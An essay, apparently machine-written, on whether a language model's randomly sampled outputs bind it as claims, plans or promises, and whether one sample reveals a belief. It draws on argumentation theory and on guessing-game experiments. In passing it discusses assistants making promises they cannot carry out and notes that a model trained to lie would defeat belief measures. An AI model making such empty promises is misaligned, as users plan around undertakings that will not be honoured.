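# Whether a Language Model's Sampled Past Outputs Should Count as Its Commitments

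## Sampled statements and three kinds of commitment

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and coding tools, generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of the draw, the model might well have given a different answer if the user had asked again. But the answer it did give stays in the conversation, where the user relies on it and it becomes part of the model's input for any further text.

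*Commitment* here means being answerable for what one says. Someone who asserts something has to defend it or take it back, and someone who promises to do something has to do it or be released from the promise. Philosophers of language and argumentation theorists have worked out in some detail how people acquire commitments and get rid of them. But they had in mind speakers whose words come from a belief or an intention, and sampling from a probability distribution over possible sentences is a rather different source.

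Suppose an assistant of this kind writes three statements to an engineer during a software project. She asks whether a library will run on the company's old server, and it answers, "The library supports Python 3.9." If she asked the same question a hundred times, it would give that answer about sixty times, and the other forty times it would say that the library needs a newer version of Python. Later, while setting up a database, it writes, "I'll call the table orders." It could as easily have picked "purchases", and nothing in the project favours either name. Just before she leaves, it writes, "I'll send you the report when the tests pass."

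These sentences can go wrong in different ways, although they look similar and the same process produced them. The statement about Python can be false. The table name cannot be false, but it can be inconvenient, or the model can stop using it halfway, so that part of the code refers to a table that does not exist. The report can fail to arrive, which would give the engineer a different kind of complaint from any she might have about a badly chosen name.

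### How the draw works

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the sequence of tokens so far (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This input sequence is the *context*, and after the first step it includes the model's own output. In a chat, the user's messages alternate with the model's replies in the context, which grows as the conversation continues. One output drawn in this way is a *sample*.

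A whole sentence has a probability too. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

P(w₁ … wₖ | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₖ | question, w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

Under this formula, no single wording of the Python answer needs a probability near 60%, because the 60% is the sum over the many ways to write that the library works with 3.9. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so the practical method is *resampling*, which means asking the model the same thing again, from the same context, to see how its answers are distributed. In a hundred fresh answers, 60%, give or take about five points, would say that the library works with 3.9 (the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049).

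Current assistants complicate the picture, since most of them write out some reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning comes from draws as well. With r standing for a stretch of reasoning,

P(claim | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(claim | question, r)

For instance, the reasoning might start from an old compatibility table in six draws out of ten and from a recent release note in the other four, with each start almost always leading to its own answer. Within any single turn, the conclusion would then look firm and well supported by the reasoning. The variation would show up only in a comparison with other draws, which the engineer never sees.

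How much the draw matters depends on the *temperature*, a setting T that rescales the probabilities before the draw. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), divided by the sum of all the rescaled values so that the total is still one. For simplicity, assume the Python answer depended on a single token, with a 60% probability for one option and 40% for the other. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the more likely token rises to about 69%, at T = 2 it falls to about 55%, and as T approaches zero its probability approaches 100%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways developers can limit the draw: top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold.

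Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the problem, because the assistant can still give different answers to the same question. The weights of a trained model are fixed, so the same text should always yield the same distribution. But the hardware adds up long columns of numbers in an order that can depend on which other users' requests the server is handling, and because the numbers are rounded, the order affects the result. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change reverses their order, and the texts differ from that point on. They cite repeated runs at temperature zero in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages.

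A more serious difficulty is that always taking the likelier token leaves the underlying distribution as divided as it was. The assistant would tell every engineer who asked that the library supports Python 3.9, and no answer would reflect the 40% probability of the alternative. Its answers would be more repeatable, but it would have no better grounds for them.

Developers often cannot change the sampling temperature of the newest models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, lists fourteen models that reject any temperature other than the default, and the version of the interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that specifies a temperature. According to *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek's models accept the setting when they reason before answering, but it has no effect. For practical purposes,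 random sampling is therefore a fixed part of how these assistants write, and any account of their commitments has to start from that fact.

### What reaches a later turn

An hour later the engineer asks whether she can install everything on the old server. To stand by its earlier statement or take it back, the assistant needs some information from the earlier exchange.

The text of earlier turns is available to the model because the developer's program sends the whole history again with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request for text as independent and stateless, and DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* says that DeepSeek's server likewise keeps no record of the context. OpenAI also offers to store conversations itself, but it still bills all the earlier text as input on each turn, as one would expect if the model has to process it again. The model's record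 of a conversation is therefore only as complete and accurate as the text supplied to it. If a developer deletes the sentence about Python from the history, nothing in the assistant's input indicates that it ever wrote that sentence.

Internal activations also persist, in a sense. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, and services cache some of these to save time and money when the conversation continues. The cached numbers depend only on the text up to that token and on the model's weights, which do not change during a conversation. If a server discards the cache and runs the same model over the same text, it gets the same numbers, apart from rounding. Under Anthropic's caching rules, when a piece of earlier reasoning drops out of the context, the cache no longer matches from that position onward, because the numbers depend on the preceding text. The cache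 therefore can't reveal anything about what lay behind the statement that the library supports Python 3.9 beyond what the text and weights already determine.

The word "supports" resulted from the model's probability distribution and a random number. A later pass over the same preceding text can recompute the distribution, though whether the model can also report it is a separate and difficult question. The random number, which happened to fall on one side of a dividing line, was not saved in any message or cache. Even if it had been, it would explain very little, because a number such as 0.37 is not a reason in favour of Python 3.9.

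Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the gap with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start and stick to it, but the chatbot, as they describe it, never picks one. It generates each answer as the game goes on, consistent with its earlier answers, and each answer shrinks the set of objects that still fit. If the person gives up, the chatbot names one of these. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

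They add in a footnote that the program could easily overcome this shortcoming by writing the object down in an internal monologue that the user does not see. Reasoning models now routinely write such monologues, so the description no longer fits all assistants. However, the repair works only if the model can still see the hidden note on the next turn, and services differ in whether they keep it.

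Anthropic's current Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, by default keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in the context. Older models, and the small Haiku models up to version 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar change. By default, its models before GPT-5.6 start each new turn without the reasoning from previous turns, while the GPT-5.6 family includes it. Google's *Thought Signatures* explains that, starting with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model uses its reasoning from every previous turn if the developer's program sends it back. DeepSeek's V4 models ignore the reasoning from past turns unless the model used a tool during those turns, in which case the developer must return the reasoning with every subsequent request. If an assistant on DeepSeek's service silently chose an elephant in its opening reasoning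 for a guessing game played without tools, it would no longer have access to that choice by the second question.

Even when a service keeps the reasoning, it does so under conditions. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* ties each block of reasoning to everything before it in the conversation and to the models that can read it. If the developer's program edits an earlier message, the request either fails or goes ahead without the reasoning that followed the edit. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the new model has to continue from the old one's replies without being able to read the reasoning behind them. This can happen without anyone asking for it, for example when a service hands a conversation to a second model because the first has refused.

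Retained reasoning would help the engineer's assistant when asked about the old server, because it could see that it had relied on a compatibility table and had never looked at the release notes. But the reasoning does not explain why the model drew that answer rather than another, because the reasoning was also sampled, and nobody stored the random numbers used to pick its tokens. The engineer never saw the reasoning either. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on its recent models only if the developer requests one. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning. This matters because, on the best-known account of commitment, a speaker's commitments depend only on what has passed between the parties.

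### Claims, plans and promises

The account comes from the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970). Walton and Johnson (2011) summarise it in *Editors' Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Hamblin. Two parties take turns in a dialogue. Each has a commitment store, which is a set of propositions, and their moves add propositions to the stores or retract them. A commitment is a proposition that a party has "gone on record as accepting". Walton and Johnson contrast this with the model that was dominant in philosophy when Hamblin wrote and, in their view, still is. In that model, a rational agent consists of private, internal beliefs, desires and intentions, and it justifies what it says by appealing to its beliefs.

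Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993) illustrates the appeal of the public version with an old trick question: "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is unfair to a witness who has admitted nothing, but it may be quite reasonable if she has already conceded under cross-examination that she used to cheat. Its fairness depends on the history of the exchange, not on what she or the questioner believes. Walton therefore treats commitment as something to infer from what a person says and does in dealing with another, and he rejects the view that it is a state of mind.

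Walton does go beyond Hamblin in recognizing commitments that are never spoken, which he calls "dark-side" commitments. His example is a conservative think tank that proposed a much larger national health-care system, although critics held that its general position committed it to the opposite. The other party can always test for such a commitment by asking the speaker directly. An assistant's hidden reasoning is hard to count as a dark-side commitment. The critics could infer the think tank's commitment from what everybody knew about conservatives, but the engineer has no comparable way to infer that her assistant consulted one compatibility table and no release notes.

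Hamblin's commitment store and a model's context are easy to confuse because both record a conversation and shape what may come next. But the context contains everything, including questions, quotations, rejected drafts and retracted remarks. Suppose the assistant corrects an earlier claim by writing, "I was wrong, the library needs Python 3.10." Hamblin's rules remove the earlier claim from the store, but it stays in the context, and the model reads it again with the correction on every later turn. Deriving a store from a context requires rules that determine which sentences count as moves and what each move does.

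A *claim* is a statement that something is so, and it commits the speaker to defend it or withdraw it. *Withdrawal* means openly taking back a claim so that others stop relying on it. Walton developed his view with Erik Krabbe, and their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) separates assertions, which the speaker has to defend on request, from concessions, which the speaker merely lets the other side use as premises. Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that whoever asserts something licenses others to reason from it and repeat it, and that they may refer anyone who challenges them back to the original speaker. Brandom also holds speakers to the consequences of what they assert, whether or not they acknowledge them. The engineer may therefore infer that the library will not prevent an installation on the old server, and may tell her colleagues so. If one of them objects, she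 may refer the objection to the assistant, which has to give grounds for its statement or withdraw it.

How easily a speaker can withdraw a statement depends on the kind of conversation. In an inquiry, as Walton describes it, the parties try to build only on what they can establish, and the rules do not generally permit retraction because the purpose is to make retraction unnecessary. Speakers can retract more easily in casual argument, at least until someone insists on exact definitions. It is an open question which of these a session with a coding assistant resembles. A remark made while comparing options is probably closer to casual argument, and an answer to a direct question about compatibility, on which an installation depends, is closer to an inquiry.

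"I'll call the table orders" is a *plan*, a choice about what to do that stands until there is reason to reopen it. It fits this scheme poorly because it reports nothing that could be true or false about the library or the database. In the classic treatment, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. On his account, it settles a matter, so the person stops weighing the alternatives unless something relevant comes up. It also structures further thinking, since the person now has to work out how to carry it out and rule out options that conflict with it. Once the assistant has settled on "orders", the next query has to read from "orders", and another table needs a different name.

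*Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, expresses this persistence in logic. In their account, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to be true that it believes is not yet true, and will not give the goal up until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never can. In a weaker version, the goal depends on some further reason, and the agent may also drop the goal if that reason lapses. The weaker version suits the table name. If it turns out that the database already has a table with that name, the assistant may change it, and nobody could fairly complain as long as it changed the rest of the code to match. It is less clear whether drawing the token "orders" amounts to choosing in Bratman's sense, which depends on whether a language model can have plans, or any other commitments, at all.

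The sentence about the report also begins with "I'll", but it gives the engineer a standing that she does not have with regard to the table. A *promise* is an undertaking owed to someone, the *creditor*, who can cancel it. John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) lists the conditions for making a promise properly. The speaker says that he will do something. The hearer would prefer that he do it, and the speaker believes this. It is not obvious to both that he would do it anyway. He intends to do it, and, most importantly, his words count as placing him under an obligation. David Owens's *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) argues that a promise gives the creditor authority over whether the speaker must perform, and that this authority is worth having in itself, whether or not the performance does her any good. *Release* is the use of that authority to cancel the promise. The engineer can release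 the assistant by writing "never mind the report", but the assistant cannot release itself by deciding that the report has become pointless.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a formal version of this to chatbots, based on Munindar Singh's work on software agents. A debtor owes a creditor some action within a certain period once a condition holds, unless the debtor is released first. In the running example, the assistant is the debtor, the engineer is the creditor, the action is sending the report, and the condition is that the tests pass. Nobody has mentioned a period. The paper also cites Searle's point that a promise presupposes the ability to carry it out, and the assistant may be unable to send the report. Many assistants run only when the user writes to them. Unless this one has a tool that restarts it when the tests finish, it will not be running when it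 is supposed to send the report, and its promise is what the paper calls an empty commitment.

Their rules for identifying promises also help separate promises from plans. They exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), polite closings, and narration of what the program is about to do within the same turn, such as "let me check that" followed by a tool call. If the assistant announces the table name and creates the table in the same turn, its sentence counts as narration. But the same five words would have been a promise if the engineer had asked the assistant to use the name "orders" because a colleague's program depends on it, and the assistant had agreed.

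| Kind | What creates it | What it requires | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Putting a statement forward to others as being so | A defence if somebody challenges it | Open withdrawal |
| Plan | Settling on one course of action | Acting on it, and fitting later choices to it | Completion, or a reason to reopen the choice |
| Promise | Undertaking an act to a creditor | Doing it when the condition holds | Performance, or release by the creditor |

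### Believing, being consistent and feeling bound

People easily confuse commitment with belief, consistency, or a feeling of being bound, because these tend to occur together in ordinary speakers. Cases distinguish them better than definitions do. Walton and Johnson concede that attempts to draw a precise line between commitment and belief have failed, and suspect that this is because there is no agreed definition of belief.

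A programmer means to tell a colleague that a library supports Python 3.10 but says "3.9" by mistake. Her colleague can't know this and goes to install the library on the old server. If she notices the slip, she has to withdraw the statement. Saying nothing would wrong her colleague, even though she never believed what she said. But she has no duty to defend the statement, and nobody would blame her for dropping it at once. So even if her slip is not an assertion because she didn't intend those words, it still creates one of the two duties that come with a claim, the duty to withdraw it.

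A slip of the tongue is a departure from what the speaker meant to say. When a model's sampled answers to a question split sixty to forty, it is far from obvious what would count as the intended answer, so an unlucky sample can't easily be classified as a slip.

Commitment and consistency can each occur without the other. Walton describes a man called Smith who is closing an important business deal when he learns that his small daughter is ill at day care and needs him. Smith has commitments to his job and to his family, and he cannot honour both that afternoon. He has also made speeches to his wife about putting family before work. If he stays at the meeting, his inconsistency does not release him from what he said, and she can hold the speeches against him only because he is still committed to them. Conversely, an assistant at temperature zero may give the same answer about Python to everyone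 who asks, and repeat it word for word when somebody demands a reason. It would be completely consistent without having defended its answer.

A speaker can make a promise without feeling bound by it. A builder who promises to finish by Friday just to get a customer off the telephone may have no intention of doing so and feel no obligation, but he has still promised, and the customer is entitled to complain on Saturday. Searle saw that his own requirement of a sincere intention could not be right for such cases, so he loosened it to require only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention, whether or not he has it. We can therefore ask whether an assistant owes the report it promised without first establishing what, if anything, it is like for the assistant to promise.

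The case that bears most directly on sampling is a coin toss, which shows that a random origin does not by itself cancel a commitment. Suppose two friends cannot choose between a Thai restaurant and a Lebanese one. One of them tosses a coin, it lands on the side for the Thai restaurant, and she tells the other to be there at seven. At half past six she realizes that the coin could just as easily have landed the other way. That is true, but it doesn't entitle her to go to the Lebanese restaurant while her friend waits at the Thai one.

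Deciding by coin toss affects the three sentences differently. For the table name it is harmless, because either name would have served and the plan never depended on a reason for preferring one. For the report it is irrelevant. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to promise his neighbour a lift to the airport, and then promises it, owes her the lift, and she need never hear about the coin. For the claim about Python the toss does damage. Someone who lets a coin decide whether he says that the library supports 3.9 must still answer for the claim, but he has no grounds to offer when challenged. All he can honestly do is withdraw it or look for the grounds he should have had before he spoke.

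The coin example may not fully carry over to a language model. The woman resolved to go by the coin, looked at the result, accepted it and sent the message herself. A critic can fairly say that her commitment comes from this adoption and that the coin only supplied the name of the restaurant. A language model has no obvious equivalent to looking at the coin, because the random draw produces the words of the statement itself. A follower of Hamblin would reply that the words went to the engineer as the assistant's answer, and that going on record is all the adoption a commitment requires. The coin example shows that randomness alone does not stop a statement from binding, but it does not settle whether the model made a commitment in the first place.

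That leaves two questions. One is whether a sampled statement *should* bind the model that produced it. If it does, then on later turns the assistant should defend its answer about Python, or at least withdraw it openly, keep to the table name, and send the report. The engineer clearly gains from an assistant she can hold to its word, but she gains much less if an answer that had a 40% chance of coming out the other way becomes the premise for everything built afterwards.

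The other question is in what sense such a statement could bind a speaker that may have no lasting beliefs and starts each turn from a text. A related doubt is whether the outputs of such systems mean anything at all. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a mortgage applicant, Lucie, who receives a credit score of 550 from a neural network and wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her. They look for the answer largely outside the network, in its history and surroundings. Hamblin's account similarly places commitment outside the speaker's head, which makes it a natural starting point for a speaker whose mental states are in dispute.

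The two questions can have different answers. Someone may think that assistants should stand by what they have written, because users have to plan around something, and still think "commitment" is only a loose term when no one is there to be answerable. Someone else may think that a model can have commitments, but that a statement about Python 3.9 sampled with 60% probability is a poor candidate for one.

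## Whether one sampled answer shows what a model believes

Even if the engineer may hold her assistant to its answer about Python, she may still wonder whether the assistant believes it. There is a short argument that a single answer cannot tell her:

The first premise is that beliefs are stable. Someone who believes that the library supports Python 3.9 will say so today and tomorrow, however people word the question.

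A sampled answer is one draw from the range of answers the model could have given to the same question.

Conclusion: A sampled answer need not express a belief.

This conclusion is fairly modest, since many sampled answers may still express beliefs. It does not imply that a system whose answers vary has no beliefs at all. Much of the evidence that seems to support that stronger claim comes from guessing games.

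### Secrets that nobody chose

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions without ever settling on an object, so regenerating its last reply can produce a different object. They call the probability distribution over the objects that still fit its answers a superposition.

They think the same is true of the character the chatbot plays. An actor studies a part in advance, but a chatbot is more like an improviser. Many possible characters fit the conversation so far, and each reply leaves fewer of them. Their example is a model that names France as world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. A person who did this would be sincerely mistaken. In their view, the model cannot be sincere or insincere, because it only plays a character who has beliefs.

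On this many-characters view, the model could answer the engineer as any of many possible assistants, about 60% of whom think that the library works with 3.9, and her one answer comes from whichever assistant was sampled. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been further trained as assistants. Companies now train their assistants to keep to one character, which should make the possible assistants much less varied. Even different characters can agree on some answers. For example, nearly any character who passes for a helpful assistant will say that the capital of France is Paris.

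Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has settled on a secret. They told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that it had done so, they asked, "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", or the same question about another number. They asked each of the ten questions 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and added up the ten rates of "yes".

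The total should be 1 for any honest player who picks a number before hearing the question. Take a woman who thinks of a number from 1 to 3, and who picks 1 on 20% of occasions, 2 on 50% and 3 on 30%. Over many fresh rounds she says "yes" to "Is it 1?" 20% of the time, to "Is it 2?" 50% of the time and to "Is it 3?" 30% of the time. With x as her number,

P(yes | "Is it 1?") + P(yes | "Is it 2?") + P(yes | "Is it 3?") = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + P(x = 3) = 1

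Her preferences among the numbers don't matter, because exactly one of the three questions would have got a "yes" in each round. This constraint doesn't apply to a player with no number in mind. His total is 0 if he always says "no" on the reasoning that any particular guess is probably wrong, and 1.5 if he tosses a coin each time.

Eleven of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested had totals within 0.05 of zero, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. A few came close to 1, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But a total of 1 does not prove that the model chose a number, since saying "yes" at random one time in ten would give the same total. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, the same GPT-4o scored 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 1.6 for numbers up to 5 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so its total near 1 for numbers up to 10 was probably a coincidence. At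 a temperature of 0.1, its total for ten numbers was 0.985, but almost all of that came from saying "yes" to 7, which reflects a the model's general preference for 7 rather than a choice made in that conversation.

They also tested whether GPT-4o would contradict itself by telling it to think of an object and then asking it up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. A game ended in contradiction once none of the 60 objects on their list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its 200 games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed object, but their control experiment makes this doubtful. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every question, it still finished only 21% of games, and when they also supplied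 the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it finished 27.5%. Most games would apparently have failed even with a fixed object, perhaps because the model compares objects badly.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps the same secret throughout a guessing game. One model was supposed to secretly select one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities such as objects, and a second model tried to guess it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had selected, without disturbing the game itself. GPT-4o's answer differed from the previous one on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with entities. However, another model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers in the game, so an ordinary player would have noticed nothing wrong.

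Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as shifts in the model's internal belief about its target. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model had no such belief. If every game opens with the same instruction and the same reply, "DONE", the model is in the same state at that point in every game, so it cannot have made a choice in one game that it did not make in the others. Asking which item it selected adds new text, and the model answers from all the text so far.

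Shkolnikov tested this on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the text contained no choice, their answers spread over all ten options. When it included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned about 99.9% of the probability to that option, and the drift nearly disappeared. When a model drew a choice at random and the choice stayed in the conversation, its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

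*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves the point generally. Suppose the secret six-letter word could still be JUNGLE or SYSTEM, and the player asks whether it contains a U. The right answer is "yes" for JUNGLE and "no" for SYSTEM. A model that can read only the public conversation has the same text to work from in both cases, so its probability of answering "yes" is the same, and it cannot be reliably right in both. The proof does not apply to a model that plays the same word in every game, much as GPT-4o did with 7. In the paper's tests, four open-weight models that could read only the public conversation stuck to one word in at most 12% of Hangman games. When the same models could also read their own earlier reasoning, they did so in between 82% and 98% of games.

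Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game on commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3's reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY on the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A on the next turn, it replied that there was none, because the word was now JUNGLE. Several services now pass earlier reasoning back to the model, which removes this cause of failure.

### Choices and facts

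None of these results shows that a model lacks beliefs about Paris or Python. A secret number has to be chosen during a conversation and kept until the end, and the text is the only thing specific to that conversation where a model could keep it. What a model learned about France in training is stored in its weights, which are the same in every conversation and for every sampled answer. In twenty questions, regenerating the answer showed that the model had not settled on an object. Regenerating the answer to "What is the capital of France?" a hundred times should give Paris every time, which is no evidence that the model lacks a belief.

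Concluding from the games that a model lacks beliefs requires the further assumption that anyone who cannot keep an unwritten secret in mind cannot keep anything in mind. People with severe amnesia are a counterexample, since someone who forgets within a minute which number she picked may still know the capital of France.

Samples can also mislead about facts in more than one way. Shkolnikov showed models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five, measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before sampling an answer. The usual sampling settings often ruled out the less likely answer. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of the false answers came from models that had ranked the true answer higher. A reader who took one of these as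 the model's opinion would have been wrong about which answer the model favored.

In other cases, even a hundred sampled answers may leave out something the model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the factual knowledge models encode internally with what they express. It reports an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly by the internal measure but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

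### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Premise 1 requires a belief to be stable but does not specify what has to be stable. One well-known answer comes from interpretationism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances in which it makes predictions, and how easily one can derive those predictions. Suppose somebody tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then writes that Lu reads French and holds office hours. One could in principle explain this from the model's billions of weights, but it is far easier to explain it by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor, and the prediction is nearly as good.

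Interpretationists can tolerate some inconsistency, since people also misspeak and misremember. If a model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, crediting it with that belief may still be useful, provided it later says that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu conflict wildly, they can't be explained by a belief about Lu, and if its answers conflict on every subject, the model has no beliefs. An interpretationist would therefore want to know whether the engineer's assistant also writes code that runs on 3.9 and leaves out any advice to upgrade. One answer is too small a part of such a pattern to establish or refute it.

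*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, likewise counts something as a belief only if the model's answers agree across several related questions, and larger models pass this check more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a much more demanding test, treating a belief as a hidden quantity that any one output reflects only noisily. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and made 16 different requests about each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet.

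If a model has a definite degree of belief that a certain player is the werewolf, one number between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. Overall, the results are good evidence against the idea that a model can't have beliefs if its answers are randomly sampled, because Smolin and Wilder sampled every response at temperature 1.

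They also found that a model's belief depends partly on which line of reasoning it samples. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the replies came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So if the engineer's assistant happens to start from an old compatibility table, it may believe for the rest of that conversation that 3.9 will work, while another copy of the same model believes that it won't.

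Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that models merely accept things rather than believe them. To accept something is to treat it as settled for practical purposes. A treasurer, for example, may budget as if a grant will not arrive while thinking that it probably will. Belief responds to evidence and should not vary with the stakes, whereas acceptance can. If the assistant stopped treating 3.9 as supported only because the engineer said the server belonged to a hospital, acceptance would be the better description. Friedman and Duede also point to philosophers who think that human beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. If those philosophers are right, Premise 1 requires beliefs to be more stable than human beliefs are.

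Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of sampling by looking for belief inside the network. For instance, they have trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede say there is still no consensus on whether these researchers have found belief.

### Strength of belief

A sceptic may accept these patterns and still deny that they have anything to do with belief about the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because training consists in predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept something close to this for base models. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that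 one is a head chef. A base model's internal states succeed whenever they help to predict text, true or not. But further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states, which may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they take to be true.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan adds that we can use the word "belief" less cautiously as systems become able to see, look things up and run code. An assistant that can try to install the library on 3.9 and read the error message is better placed to have a belief about it than one that can only continue a conversation.

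For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read off how strong a belief is, which philosophers call a *credence*. One asks the model whether something is the case and looks at the probabilities of its possible replies. Let A be the total probability of all the ways to agree and D the total for all the ways to disagree. Then

credence = A / (A + D)

If the assistant would agree that the library supports 3.9 with probability 54%, disagree with probability 36% and avoid the question with probability 10%, its credence in that claim is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. This calculation is meant only for beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

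They also hold that such a model's credences ought to be coherent, so that its credences in a statement and in its opposite add up to 1, because incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the library supports 3.9 and, when asked the opposite question, a credence of 0.6 that it does not. A standard measure of error adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Whether or not the library supports 3.9, the error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower error whatever the facts are.

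On this account, two contradictory samples do not prove that a model is incoherent. An assistant that tells one engineer "yes" and another "no" may have a credence of 0.6 in "yes" and 0.4 in "no", which add up to 1, as coherence requires. This requirement applies to the whole distribution, so a single sample is not enough to show whether the model meets it.

The account also distinguishes between answers that look the same. If a model gives an answer on 99% of draws, the chance that two fresh answers agree is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. For the Python answer it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, barely above the 50% for two coin flips. For most purposes, it is reasonable to treat the first kind of answer as what the model thinks. But "the model believes that the library supports 3.9" is a poor summary of the second case, because "the model is undecided" describes it nearly as well.

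But the share of draws is not always a good guide to strength of belief. In Smolin and Wilder's analysis, the probability that a model decides to act depends on its degree of belief z through

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where log-odds means ln(p / (1 − p)), and b measures how sharply the model switches from one decision to the other. Take a = 0 and a degree of belief of 0.6. If b is 1, the model acts on 60% of draws, but if b is 10, it acts on about 98%. They found that stronger models came closer to a sharp switch. So a capable model may give the same answer nearly every time on the strength of a rather weak belief, just as a careful person who thinks rain slightly more likely than not may take an umbrella every time. Resampling shows how firm an answer is, and a firm answer can rest on a narrow balance of evidence.

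### Taking the likeliest word

A developer might try to avoid this by having the software always choose the most likely next word. That would remove the random draw, so Premise 2 would no longer be literally true. But the answer would still be only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and small changes in wording could still reverse it.

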